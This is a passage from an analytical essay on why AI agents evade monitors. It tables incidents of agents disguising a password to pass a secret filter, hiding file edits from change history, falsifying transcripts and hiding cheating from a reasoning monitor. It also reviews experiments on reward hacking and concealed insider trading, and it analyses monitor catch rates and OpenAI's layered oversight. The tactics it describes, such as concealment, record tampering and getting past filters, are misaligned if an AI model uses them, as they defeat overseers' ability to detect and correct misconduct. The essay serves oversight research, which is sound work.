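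| Sony BMG's XCP | The computer's owner | The vendor did | Yes | Disclosure, with weaker protection | Nothing; people designed it |
| Ofria's digital organisms | A test of copying speed | No | Yes | Copying at the old speed | Fast copying that the test missed |
| OpenAI's penalised model | A monitor reading its reasoning | Not established | Yes, by cutting the reward | Often, but harder | Cheating that the monitor missed |
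| MegaCorp's disguised password | A filter for secrets | Yes, once it had blocked a post | Yes | Refusing, which the instructions discouraged | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview's hidden file edits | The project's change history | Yes | No, but it could expose the edits | Asking for permission | Some rule-breaking; concealment unclear |
| Hugging Face agents' false records | A check of transcripts that did not exist | They wrongly believed in it | They thought so | Reporting failure | Cheating; falsification unclear |
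| Mythos 5's cover-up in the UK test | A developer reviewing its code | Yes | Yes | Giving up | Less practice at accepting failure than an unreleased version had |

A detector was an obstacle in seven of the eight cases, counting the check that the Hugging Face agents only imagined. But the table contains only cases where evasion happened, so it can't show that obstacles usually lead to evasion. If 1,000 agents run into a filter and ten of them hide something to get past it, a table of those ten would list a filter in every case, even though only 1% of the agents that met the filter hid anything. A fair test of any pressure has to include agents that faced it and hid nothing.

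### Obstacles and impossible tasks

Many agents stop when they meet an obstacle, as MegaCorp's backup and social media agents usually did. A detector can provoke evasion without blocking anything, as when Mythos Preview hid its edits from a change history that had not prevented them.

An impossible task seems more likely to cause evasion, because honest work can't succeed. Even so, two Claude models never cheated on the impossible programming tasks that Ozer and Nti set, while Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. One of those Claude models, Sonnet 5.5, did cheat in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, each time by writing a special case for the faulty test, and the other two models together passed 7 of 300. The two experiments used different problems and instructions, so a model's rate of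 cheating is not fixed.

Repeated failure did not seem to drive the cheating. In 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any tests, and the number of consecutive failures predicted cheating no better than chance. Ghosh did this analysis after the experiment, but it suggests that the agents read the faulty test and decided at once to satisfy it.

When asked, the agents also disclosed the special case in their final reports in all 55 instances. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all. This looks more like omission than concealment. In three runs that are harder to classify, Sonnet altered a test, ran it and immediately restored it, so the final files showed no change. It may have been experimenting or trying to hide the change.

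### Something to hide, and someone to hide it from

In a 2023 experiment on pressure and concealment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager who receives an insider tip. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, recounts that GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided mentioning it to a fictional manager, although the prompt did not tell it to lie. How often it traded depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged such behaviour.

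GPT-4 is long out of date, but later researchers have reused the scenario. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran it on seven open models and varied, among other things, how likely detection seemed. The share of runs that end in a concealed trade is

P(trade and conceal) = P(trade) × P(conceal, given a trade)

Among agents working alone, about 20% traded and concealed the reason when the risk of detection was high (0.221 × 0.893), compared with about 40% when it was low (0.454 × 0.882). The higher risk halved concealed trading by discouraging agents from trading. Those that did trade concealed the reason about nine times in ten at either level of risk. They may have been the agents most inclined to deceive, so the figures don't prove that risk has no effect on how honestly a given agent reports.

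In this scenario, agents that committed a violation nearly always hid it, but this was not true elsewhere. Kimi K3 at least partly disclosed the conflict in all 83 episodes where it cheated, and Anthropic found no cover-up in its four break-ins. One possible reason for the difference is that the trader had to justify an improper trade to its manager, while Kimi could blame a faulty test someone else had written.

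Shkolnikov tested whether models are more inclined to conceal information when the listener can still be deceived. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, were asked directly whether they had received non-public information. The experiment measured how strongly each model preferred the false answer before it picked one, because the random choice of words can produce an answer the model ranks lower. When the manager did not already know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. A general tendency to make false statements would not produce that difference. However, its size depended on the question's wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 with negative phrasing.

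Knowing about an observer can also prevent the violation. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated the same 60 impossible tasks:

| What the added sentence said | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

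The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so the prospect of detection can't fully explain the effect. Much of the effect may come from reminding the agent that someone cares about the rules.

Other models respond less helpfully. When Ozer and Nti mentioned a human auditor, the share of cheating episodes in which the model's reasoning referred to detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen, but neither model cheated less. In one condition of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), an agent whose prompt implicitly encouraged collusion colluded more after being told that its thoughts would be monitored. A warning can therefore deter an agent that has not yet broken a rule, but it can also give an agent that will break the rule anyway a reason to think about the reviewer, as seems to have happened with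 the Hugging Face agents.

### Stress, rewards and weak checks

Experimenters often use "pressure" to mean stress, such as a deadline, criticism or a threat. The evidence that stress matters is mixed. Ozer and Nti found no significant effect after correction when they combined two kinds of pressure. They later separated the two. Among the three models that cheated in their main experiment, a history of failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%.

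The evidence on commercial stress is similarly uneven. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), trading agents with falling revenue did not detectably send more misaligned messages, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the odds of such messages more than doubled. In the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a system of seller warrants kept deception near zero under higher platform fees and financial distress, but not during a price war.

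Rewards may lead to more evasion than threats do. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds either pressure, an incentive, an opportunity such as weak checking, or a conflict between goals. Across nine models and three kinds of task, these additions raised deception by an average of about 42 percentage points. In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Deception here mostly means giving a false account of the work, which is broader than hiding from a monitor.

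Adding more inducements can make a model less likely to deceive. When Xu and colleagues applied four conditions at once instead of one, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 19.3% of runs, down from 58.7%, and refused in 57.0%, up from 24.2%. Many of its transcripts contained safety warnings, so it probably saw these prompts as attempts at manipulation. A test built on dramatic threats may therefore miss deception that an ordinary bonus would elicit.

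The choice of test also changes which models look honest. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put nine models under pressure in simulated everyday apps and compared their reports with what they had done. Opus 5 deceived the user in none of 472 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 25%. In *DecepEval*, however, Opus 5 deceived in 36% of tool-use tasks and 83% of long tasks when there was an inducement. The two studies used different tasks, judges and definitions, so comparing conditions within one study is more informative than either study's rates.

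In *AgentDecept*, deception was concentrated in runs where an apparent authority gave orders or where tools or files were broken. Zhang and colleagues do not treat these counts as evidence of cause, because the categories differ in size. When they delayed an authority's notice by two turns, deception by Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 24 of 24 runs to 12 of 23. But they had chosen these tasks because the model had deceived on them when the notice was immediate, so some fall was likely even if timing made no difference.

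### Sharing and training

Agents in groups break rules more often. Onyame and colleagues had three agents gather information, recommend a strategy and make the trade. These teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs, compared with 35.4% for single agents. When they made such a trade, teams and single agents concealed it at almost the same rate, 91.4% and 90.8%. Sharing information may not be the cause of the extra trades, since the teams also divided responsibility for the decision.

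In the Hugging Face incident, sharing spread the concealment itself. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of thinking of a way to falsify a record. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the agents can't communicate, only about one of them will have the method on average, but with a shared message board they can all learn it once one agent finds it. An agent that has access to a method may still not use it, and more than 90% of the transcripts that METR studied contained no false record. An agent can also evade detection alone, as Mythos Preview did when it covered up its edits.

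Training that favours undetected cheating has the clearest experimental support as a cause of concealment, as opposed to rule-breaking in general. OpenAI had a comparison model trained without the penalty, and other researchers reproduced the result. But such training is not the only cause, because the pretrained version of Mythos Preview already concealed things.

Training can also reduce evasion. Onyame and colleagues first trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. Single agents then concealed trades in 19% of runs, down from 32%. In a second stage, the researchers had each model write its own answers and trained it to match the word choices of a small model that had already learned to be honest. Single agents hid their reasons and then lied again under direct questioning in 31% of runs before training, 16% after the first stage and 6% after the second.

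### Causes shown by experiment and causes inferred afterwards

Researchers have changed agents' behaviour by penalising detected cheating, by stating which rule took priority and by letting an agent give up. Some of these experiments measured rule-breaking, which an agent can do openly, so they provide only indirect evidence of what causes evasion.

The evidence for what caused the best-known incidents is weaker. The threat to fail the Hugging Face agents for using a forbidden method, the objection to Mythos 5's code and the urgent instructions at MegaCorp all came before the evasion and could help explain it. But nobody has published a comparison in which the same agents did the same tasks without the suspected cause.

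According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. A stronger test would remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changed. These tests could help show whether the behaviour came from a pressure in the task or from a habit the agent already had.

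### How far the comparison with malware holds

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, argue that agents can acquire the means of evasion that malware has used for decades. They consider it plausible when three conditions hold:

- The agent works over multiple steps.
- It can use tools and past interactions to investigate its surroundings.
- Selection or the prospect of deployment makes it useful to appear safe.

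They are concerned that if an agent can observe how someone is testing it, it will also respond to the test. They think the comparison with malware holds whether or not an agent has a stable goal, but they do not claim that agents are malware. They present an argument and no new experiments.

They use "evasion" to mean any tendency to behave differently under evaluation that makes the result a poor guide to other settings. This is closer to behaving better while watched than to falsifying records. The definition fits Ofria's organisms well but Mythos Preview's cover-ups poorly, because the model hid those edits during ordinary work, not to pass a test.

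Almost every agent in this comparison works in multiple steps and can investigate, including those that hid nothing, so these two conditions can't explain why some agents evade and others don't. An advantage in appearing safe explains more. Such an advantage existed when OpenAI penalised revealing reasoning, and the reasoning became less revealing. Outside a training experiment, however, it is hard to tell whether an agent had learned that appearing safe is advantageous. Evasion also arose in Ofria's organisms, which had no ability to investigate. The conditions are a reasonable guide to where evasion might occur, which is roughly how Aonzo and colleagues use them, but they don't predict which agents will evade.

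AI agents' evasion most resembles that of malware in how closely it is tailored to the detector. Virus writers varied the bytes that scanners searched for, and MegaCorp's agents changed the appearance of a password that a filter had recognised. Virus writers also shared their methods through the Mutation Engine, as the Hugging Face agents did through their message board.

Dark Avenger and the programmer T.P. returned to their viruses over months or years because they wanted recognition or enjoyed the puzzle. The AI agents mostly seem to have hidden things to finish a task, and Anthropic's and METR's investigations found no good evidence of an aim that outlasted the task. Human authors also carry techniques from one version of a virus to the next, while an agent needs a message board, saved notes or further training to carry a technique into later runs.

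Agents can move much faster than virus writers did. Two years separated the 1260 virus from the Mutation Engine, while a method of falsifying records spread among the Hugging Face agents within a day. But a virus writer could buy a scanner and see whether it caught the virus. The Hugging Face agents got no feedback from the check they expected, so they never learned that it did not exist. Training gives a model that kind of feedback through the reward, so it resembles testing malware against scanners more closely than a single run does.

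The people who wrote the first polymorphic viruses had few examples to copy, but a current model's training text includes decades of them. Similar results are therefore weak evidence of a similar process.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

If evasion is role-play by an agent that believes it is in a simulation, it should fade once the agent understands that its surroundings are real. The evidence for this is mixed. Signs that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 in only some of Anthropic's replays and in none of the UK ones, though both sets tested attacks, not cover-ups. Mythos Preview covered up its actions during real work for Anthropic's staff, where a belief that it was in a simulation would be harder to explain.

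Shkolnikov tried to separate the role from the model by stating that the trader's gains were fictional and that the model's own performance was scored separately. The model's score changed concealment by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for the trader's gains. Playing the character therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the concealment. The comparison was exploratory, and the models may not have treated the two rewards as equally large.

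If agents evade detection because they imitate their training text, evasion should follow familiar stories, vary with that text, and sometimes appear where it is useless. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, pretraining on text about misaligned AI did raise misbehaviour. Some Hugging Face agents tried to delete logs even though they suspected that the scorer read another copy, as a person covering their tracks might do from habit. In Shkolnikov's experiment, an instruction to maximise returns slightly raised concealment even when concealment would have lost money. That fits the stock character of a greedy trader better than a calculation of profit, although the models may have misunderstood the payoffs.

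The incidents best fit the explanation that evasion is ordinary problem-solving, in which an agent treats a monitor as one more obstacle. If so, the agent should evade whatever blocks its next step but make little effort to hide from anyone else. It should also stop evading when it can finish honestly or is free to report failure. MegaCorp's agents discussed the disguised password openly, and the Hugging Face agents wrote down their plans to deceive the scorer. Mythos Preview's hidden edits fit less well because nothing blocked the next step, though hiding them did protect the finished work.

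An agent that evades detection to solve a problem has not necessarily worked out how to do it from the obstacle alone. Shkolnikov gave the simulated trader a goal and a reason to conceal, and in another condition also spelled out the tactic of not mentioning the source. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. For these two models, a motive and an obstacle had much less effect than a ready-made strategy. More capable agents may need less help, but they have also been trained on more examples.

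An agent with a settled aim to deceive would instead keep concealing its actions across tasks, hide them even from observers who block nothing, and move them to wherever it thought nobody was looking. Ghosh tested the last of these behaviors by giving Sonnet a tool falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had no such tool, and never used the tool to write the cheating code. In another 40 runs, it could have edited the transcript that a reviewer would read, but it never touched the file.

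These results count against a strong tendency of this kind in Sonnet 5.5 but are less conclusive about a weak one. The experiment with the unrecorded tool had a 95% chance of detecting a shift large enough to restore the original rate of cheating, but only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size. No tampering occurred in the 40 runs, which is compatible with a true tampering rate of up to about 9%. An agent that deceived only when certain it would not be caught might also have distrusted the tool's description, and would then have behaved as Sonnet did.

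## What this means for relying on process-level oversight

If agents mostly hide things from whatever blocks their next step, a monitor that only watches may still get a fairly honest account of what they do. But an overseer who relies on an agent's steps and reasoning makes four assumptions, and at least one known case strains each of them:

1. The record is complete. Mythos Preview kept some of its file edits out of a project's change history.
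2. The agent cannot alter the record. At least 96 of the Hugging Face agents' transcripts contained false output.
3. The reasoning reflects what drives the action. OpenAI's penalised model kept cheating after its reasoning had stopped revealing it.
4. Someone acts on alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue.

A developer can do much to secure the first two assumptions by changing where and how it keeps records. The assumption that a model's reasoning reflects its actions can hold for one model and fail for the next, because it depends on the model and its training. Whether alerts lead to action depends on staff and the rules they follow.

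The monitor also has to be trustworthy. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. They propose six claims about monitoring for independent evaluators to test, including that monitors cover every internal use and that the monitors are trusted. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries of the Hugging Face transcripts shows why that trust needs testing.

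### The case for reading what agents write

Agents have so far written down a lot of what they did wrong. The MegaCorp agents discussed how to disguise a password, and the Hugging Face agents wrote out their plans to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent that, during training, copied a hidden program it had to recreate: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." A scorer that compared the two programs would have missed the copying, but a monitor that read this passage would have had good reason to flag it.

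Written reasoning can also give an earlier warning than other evidence. A network monitor can detect a break-in only after it starts, but by then the agent may have been writing about the idea for hours.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the Hugging Face activity. One of these blocks dangerous hacking tasks before they reach the model, and OpenAI says it would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the safeguard might have flagged an agent attacking only its assigned program as readily as one attacking Hugging Face.

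A more relevant safeguard is auto-review, in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions before it happens, and either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI later tested this on some of the agents' runs and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The result is preliminary, and the agents had not faced this reviewer. Agents that spent days trying to fool a scorer might have tried to fool a reviewer too.

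Flagging most of the dangerous actions may be enough to stop one agent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes three dangerous actions and the reviewer has an 80% chance of stopping each one. An attempt would then succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each made one independent attempt, between five and six would succeed on average, and they could tell the others how.

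Overseers also have few alternatives to monitoring models' reasoning. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to do so "has no good substitute now". The lack of a substitute is a reason to protect this ability, but it doesn't make the reasoning more reliable.

### What a clean transcript is worth

Suppose that a monitor reads a transcript and flags nothing. How much this should reassure an overseer depends on how often the monitor catches misconduct and how common misconduct was to begin with. Let p be the share of runs that involve misconduct and c the share of those that the monitor catches. If the monitor never flags an innocent run, the chance that a clean transcript conceals misconduct is

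p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 runs, 1,000 involve misconduct. If a monitor catches 95% of those, it misses 50. The 9,000 innocent runs also have clean transcripts, so the chance of misconduct behind a clean transcript is 50 in 9,050, or about 0.6%. If a monitor catches only 50%, it misses 500, and the chance is 500 in 9,500, or about 5.3%. A clean result from the better monitor therefore reduces the chance of misconduct from 10% by a factor of about 18, while a clean result from the weaker monitor only roughly halves it.

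If a second monitor also catches 50% and its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, the two together miss 250 runs, and the chance falls to 2.7%.

A second monitor helps much less if both monitors rely on the same incomplete record. Suppose that in 375 of the 1,000 runs the misconduct leaves no trace in the transcript, and that each monitor catches 80% of the 625 visible cases. Each then catches 500, or 50% of the total. The second monitor finds 100 of the 125 visible cases that the first one missed, so 400 runs get past both. Even a second monitor that caught every visible case would miss the 375 that leave no trace.

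| Monitoring | Runs with misconduct missed, of 1,000 | Chance of misconduct behind a clean transcript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10% |
| One monitor that catches 95% | 50 | 0.6% |
| One monitor that catches 50% | 500 | 5.3% |
| Two that catch 50% each, with unrelated misses | 250 | 2.7% |
| Two that catch 50% each, from the same incomplete record | 400 | 4.3% |

The chance that an agent cheated despite a clean transcript also depends on how often it cheats. If half of all runs at an impossible task involve cheating, and the monitor catches 50% of those, a clean transcript still leaves a one in three chance that the agent cheated. If a model always cheats on such tasks, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did, a clean transcript means the monitor missed the cheating.

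### Cases nobody caught, and monitors that change what they watch

A developer has to estimate c from misconduct it already knows about. AISI did this for a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests of advanced models. It checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The monitor may do worse on cheating that people haven't recognised.

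OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have warned staff more than a day before the breach may have a similar weakness. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A different kind of misconduct might not stand out as clearly.

The way people find cheating agents also partly explains why the known ones are so open. Suppose that 100 agents cheat openly and 100 do so without mentioning it, and that monitors catch 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Nine in ten known cheats would then be open about it, although only half of all cheats were. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence than this example might suggest, because OpenAI's staff discovered it through unusual access requests and not through the agents' reasoning, which turned out to be open.

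Monitoring can also change the behaviour it records. This happened with OpenAI's penalised model during training, and a model that already has information about monitoring may adjust its behaviour without further training. This is a practical concern with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models.

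Transformer reports that Astra can deliberately keep incriminating information out of its reasoning, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects that it is being watched. In one test, researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it. Because the researchers asked for this, the test doesn't show whether Astra would do it unprompted. Its apparent response to being watched is more troubling, because it would make the reasoning least reliable under close oversight.

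A low number of alerts is also difficult to interpret when a model is harder to monitor. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest, though AISI's simulated scenarios do not. But flags would also fall by 47%, with no change in conduct, if a monitor caught 95% of one model's misconduct and 50% of its successor's.

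The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, pre-release tests indicated that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. Developers should therefore remeasure a monitor's catch rate for each new model.

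### Remedies and their costs

Keeping records outside the agent's reach protects them from later changes. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the computers that run its agents. Staff can then compare what a computer did with what the transcript records, much as administrators exposed rootkits by examining a computer from outside. This takes storage and processing power, and somebody has to interpret the data. The sensors can also become targets, as OpenAI's security monitoring tool did in July. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls themselves.

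Locking the scorer stops an agent from raising its score by tampering. Atinafu and Cohen's lock did this with a moderate increase in running time, but a lock doesn't necessarily stop agents from trying. The Hugging Face agents had read about the public version of ExploitGym, which, OpenAI explains, checks whether an agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the days the agents spent trying to deceive one could not have raised any agent's score.

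Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI scored the test might have spared Hugging Face. It would also have taught them that they could submit flags obtained by cheating, and OpenAI would have overestimated their hacking ability. A scorer that actually checked how agents got their flags, and that they could not reach, would have avoided that problem. But agents with impossible tasks would still have had no honest way to succeed.

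Tasks therefore need to be solvable, or agents need an honest way to report failure. OpenAI counts "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the main causes of the incident. It tries to repair faulty training tasks but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution. In a test like ExploitGym, the developer may not know which tasks are possible.

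A way to report failure doesn't require that knowledge, but its effect in training depends on the scorer. Suppose that solving a task earns a reward of 1, and that on an impossible task the scorer accepts a cheated answer with probability a. If an honest report of failure earns r, training favours the report over cheating only when

r > a

If the scorer accepts 95% of cheated answers, the reward for honestly reporting failure has to exceed 0.95, so solving the task earns barely more than giving up. If a locked scorer accepts only 10%, a reward of 0.2 is enough, and solving the task still earns five times as much. Rewarding honest reports and locking the scorer therefore work better together than either does alone.

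Telling models that they may report a conflict can help even without a reward, as Ozer and Nti found. But an agent that is allowed to report failure can also give up too early, or call a hard task impossible to avoid the work. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for complex tasks, and Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5 more usable without the extra training in accepting failure.

If developers keep monitor verdicts out of training, training doesn't directly favour cheating that the monitor misses over cheating it catches. But they also give up an obvious way to train against misconduct they have found. After the July incident, OpenAI planned wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training. Training with one puts direct pressure on whatever the reward model takes as input. If the input is only the agent's actions, there is no direct pressure on its reasoning,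 but training may still favour misconduct that doesn't show in those actions.

Keeping monitor verdicts out of rewards also can't remove all selection for evading monitors. Suppose that a company trains ten versions of a model that misbehave equally often, and releases the one with the fewest flags. It has picked the version whose misbehavior its monitor is worst at detecting. A company can reduce this risk by keeping one monitor out of such decisions and using it only to check the others, but then it has to choose a model without using all of its evidence.

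Network monitoring doesn't depend on what an agent writes. It produced OpenAI's alert in June and AISI's in July. AISI describes another case, in which a configuration error had made a hacking test impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

A network monitor can't detect misconduct that stays on one computer, such as a special case written to satisfy a faulty test, or show why an agent made a connection. It works best when agents have few legitimate reasons to go online, so OpenAI now lets its research agents reach only a short list of approved destinations and has placed two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work. These restrictions slow or prevent some tasks that require browsing or extra software.

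None of this helps if staff dismiss the alert. OpenAI's new procedure aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would probably have paused the test in June. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody responds.

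False alarms make such a rule time-consuming to follow. If a company ran 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly gave 0.1% of them the most severe rating, staff would be paged 100 times a day by mistake. At half an hour each, these false alarms would take 50 hours of staff time a day. Teams with that workload may start to dismiss alerts quickly, which the rule is meant to prevent.

### OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026

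At the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system that the company now uses on its own agents. It has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- probes that read the model's internal activations,
- a model that acts as a reviewer,
- an agent that investigates,
- a further automated investigation.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Before the Hugging Face incident, its monitoring of reasoning focused mainly on employees' use of coding agents rather than on the tests in which the incident began.

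The probes are the layer most likely to catch misconduct that the transcript leaves out, because they don't depend on what the model writes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. This fits the earlier finding that probes still identified most cheating after a penalised model's reasoning had stopped revealing it. But if later layers examine only what the probes have flagged, they can't catch anything the probes miss. They could catch some of it if every layer examined every run, but the system would cost far more to operate.

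OpenAI tests its agent monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. The audits are especially useful because they can find misconduct that no monitor flagged. OpenAI also addresses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. A week earlier, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) had reported that an outside test by METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July.

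OpenAI does not treat monitoring as sufficient. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside aligning the model, isolating it and blocking dangerous requests. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and audits that try to provoke misconduct, and discusses where each method falls short. However, a model that recognises a test and controls what it writes could look good on all three methods.

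Outsiders can check such a system only with the developer's cooperation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of METR's investigation more frightening than the details of the attack. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, where they could test whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose it. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. These evaluators would see confidential work, so the company would still have a lot of influence over what they could publish.
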